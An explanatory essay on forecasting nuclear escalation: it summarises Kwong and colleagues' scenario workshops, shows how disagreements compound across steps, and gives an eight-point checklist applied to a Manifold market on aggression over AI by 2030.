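Before each workshop, participants received four one-page scenarios set in 2029. Each scenario began with 25 deaths, but the victims, the attacker and the motive varied, and some of the violence was unintentional. Participants then estimated the chance that the crisis would cross a series of thresholds. The early thresholds were 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, and nuclear use by the United States. Later ones went as far as a nuclear attack on an American state.

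For every threshold, each person gave the probability of reaching the next one. They could also add paths that skipped thresholds, such as one from the first deaths straight to nuclear use. During the first scenario, they wrote down their numbers and then, without revealing them, discussed how the crisis might escalate. This let them share knowledge without copying each other's forecasts.

Kwong and colleagues describe the result as "an extraordinary level of uncertainty", which they attribute mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works rather than to forecasting as a method. Participants disagreed about the most likely path to nuclear war, about how much the original crisis affects what follows, and, somewhat less, about whether leaders could stop after the first use. They even disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after another 100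 people had died.

Most participants agreed that an adversary would probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration, and that Washington was unlikely to respond to either with a nuclear weapon. This is a good reason to use the broad definition of "use", since a question that left out tests would have missed the first nuclear step they expected. It is also a reason not to read a forecast of nuclear "use" as a forecast of a destroyed city.

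Small disagreements about each step can produce a much larger one about the outcome. If one person gives each of four steps a 30% chance and another gives each 10%, the first puts the chance of all four at 0.81% and the second at 0.01%, so a threefold difference on each step becomes an 81-fold difference in the result. Someone who saw only the final numbers might think one of them was a pessimist. By comparing their estimates for each step, the two could find the step they disagree about most and look for evidence on it.

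The pilot has clear limits. Participants had no fixed period to forecast, because Kwong and colleagues defined the period as the length of the crisis. Nuclear specialists found this natural, but forecasters were used to a deadline. Participants at the China workshop talked mostly about how people had died, while those at the other two talked about who had died. Different people attended each workshop, so the difference may be due to the participants rather than to China.

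The scenarios were also not designed to measure AI's effect, but the same method could do that. Organisers could give half the participants a scenario in which an adversary raises its alert after an AI system reports missiles, and the other half the same scenario with an ordinary radar in place of the AI system. If both halves gave similar probabilities for the later steps, AI would matter mainly by changing how likely the alert is. Kwong and colleagues concluded that reducing the chance of nuclear alerts deserves more attention than it gets, and a false warning first produces an alert.

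Group medians differ much less than individual forecasts do. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, a factor of five apart, and Open Nuclear Network (2024) reports a median of 10% from a sample of the American public. Medians are useful for comparing groups, but they don't show how much the members of a group disagree. A reader should look for the range of the middle half of forecasts and be wary when a forecast is reported without it.

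This matters because officials act on such numbers. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in late 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later said that even a rise "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious, and that such worries partly explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons. A spread like that of the London forecasts could include both of Blinken's numbers and many smaller ones.

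### A checklist, worked on one market

The list below applies to any published probability about AI and nuclear events. The example is the Manifold market on aggression over AI, which stood at 59% and has unusually careful resolution criteria.

1. **What has to happen for a Yes?** One country must attack another, or explicitly threaten to, before January 1, 2030. The criteria use the UN General Assembly's definition of aggression from 1974, which includes invasion, bombardment and blockade. A conditional threat counts, such as "stop building that data centre or we will attack", and a vague warning doesn't. The threat must come from someone who could carry it out, such as a head of state or a senior minister.

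2. **What part must AI play?** It has to be the attacker's stated reason. The other country's AI progress can be real or imagined, and merely buying a lot of computing power is enough. AI doesn't have to do anything. This fits none of the usual causal tests, because it depends on what a government says about its motives.

3. **Does it have to be nuclear?** No. A threat to bomb a data centre with ordinary missiles would count. A reader who thinks that one such case in 20 would involve nuclear weapons should turn the 59% into about 3%.

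4. **Which cases would it miss?** An AI system that sets off a false alarm, a deepfake that leads to a nuclear threat and an automated launch would all leave the market at No, unless a government also complained about its rival's AI. People who worry about those events can't use this number.

5. **What must the public know, and when?** The reason has to be explicit, so a qualifying threat will nearly always be public. Secrecy therefore takes little away from the forecast. But a government that quietly sabotages a rival's data centre and denies it doesn't count, and many governments would prefer to do it that way.

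6. **Who answered?** Ten people, with 640 mana of trading between them, which is less than a single newcomer's free allowance. The market resolves the same way as a Metaculus question, which means that a reader can look up the forecast there. If the two are far apart, the larger crowd is probably the better guide.

7. **How old is the number?** The price was 59% on October 30, 2025, with just over four years left. At a steady rate, that is about 19% a year. If nothing has qualified by early December 2026, someone who agreed with the traders in 2025 should now say about 48%, because more than a year of the window has passed. News since then may be a reason to go higher or lower.

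8. **How would you say it in a sentence?** In October 2025, trading by ten people on a play-money site implied a 59% chance that, by 2030, some country would openly threaten or attack another because of its AI, with or without nuclear weapons.
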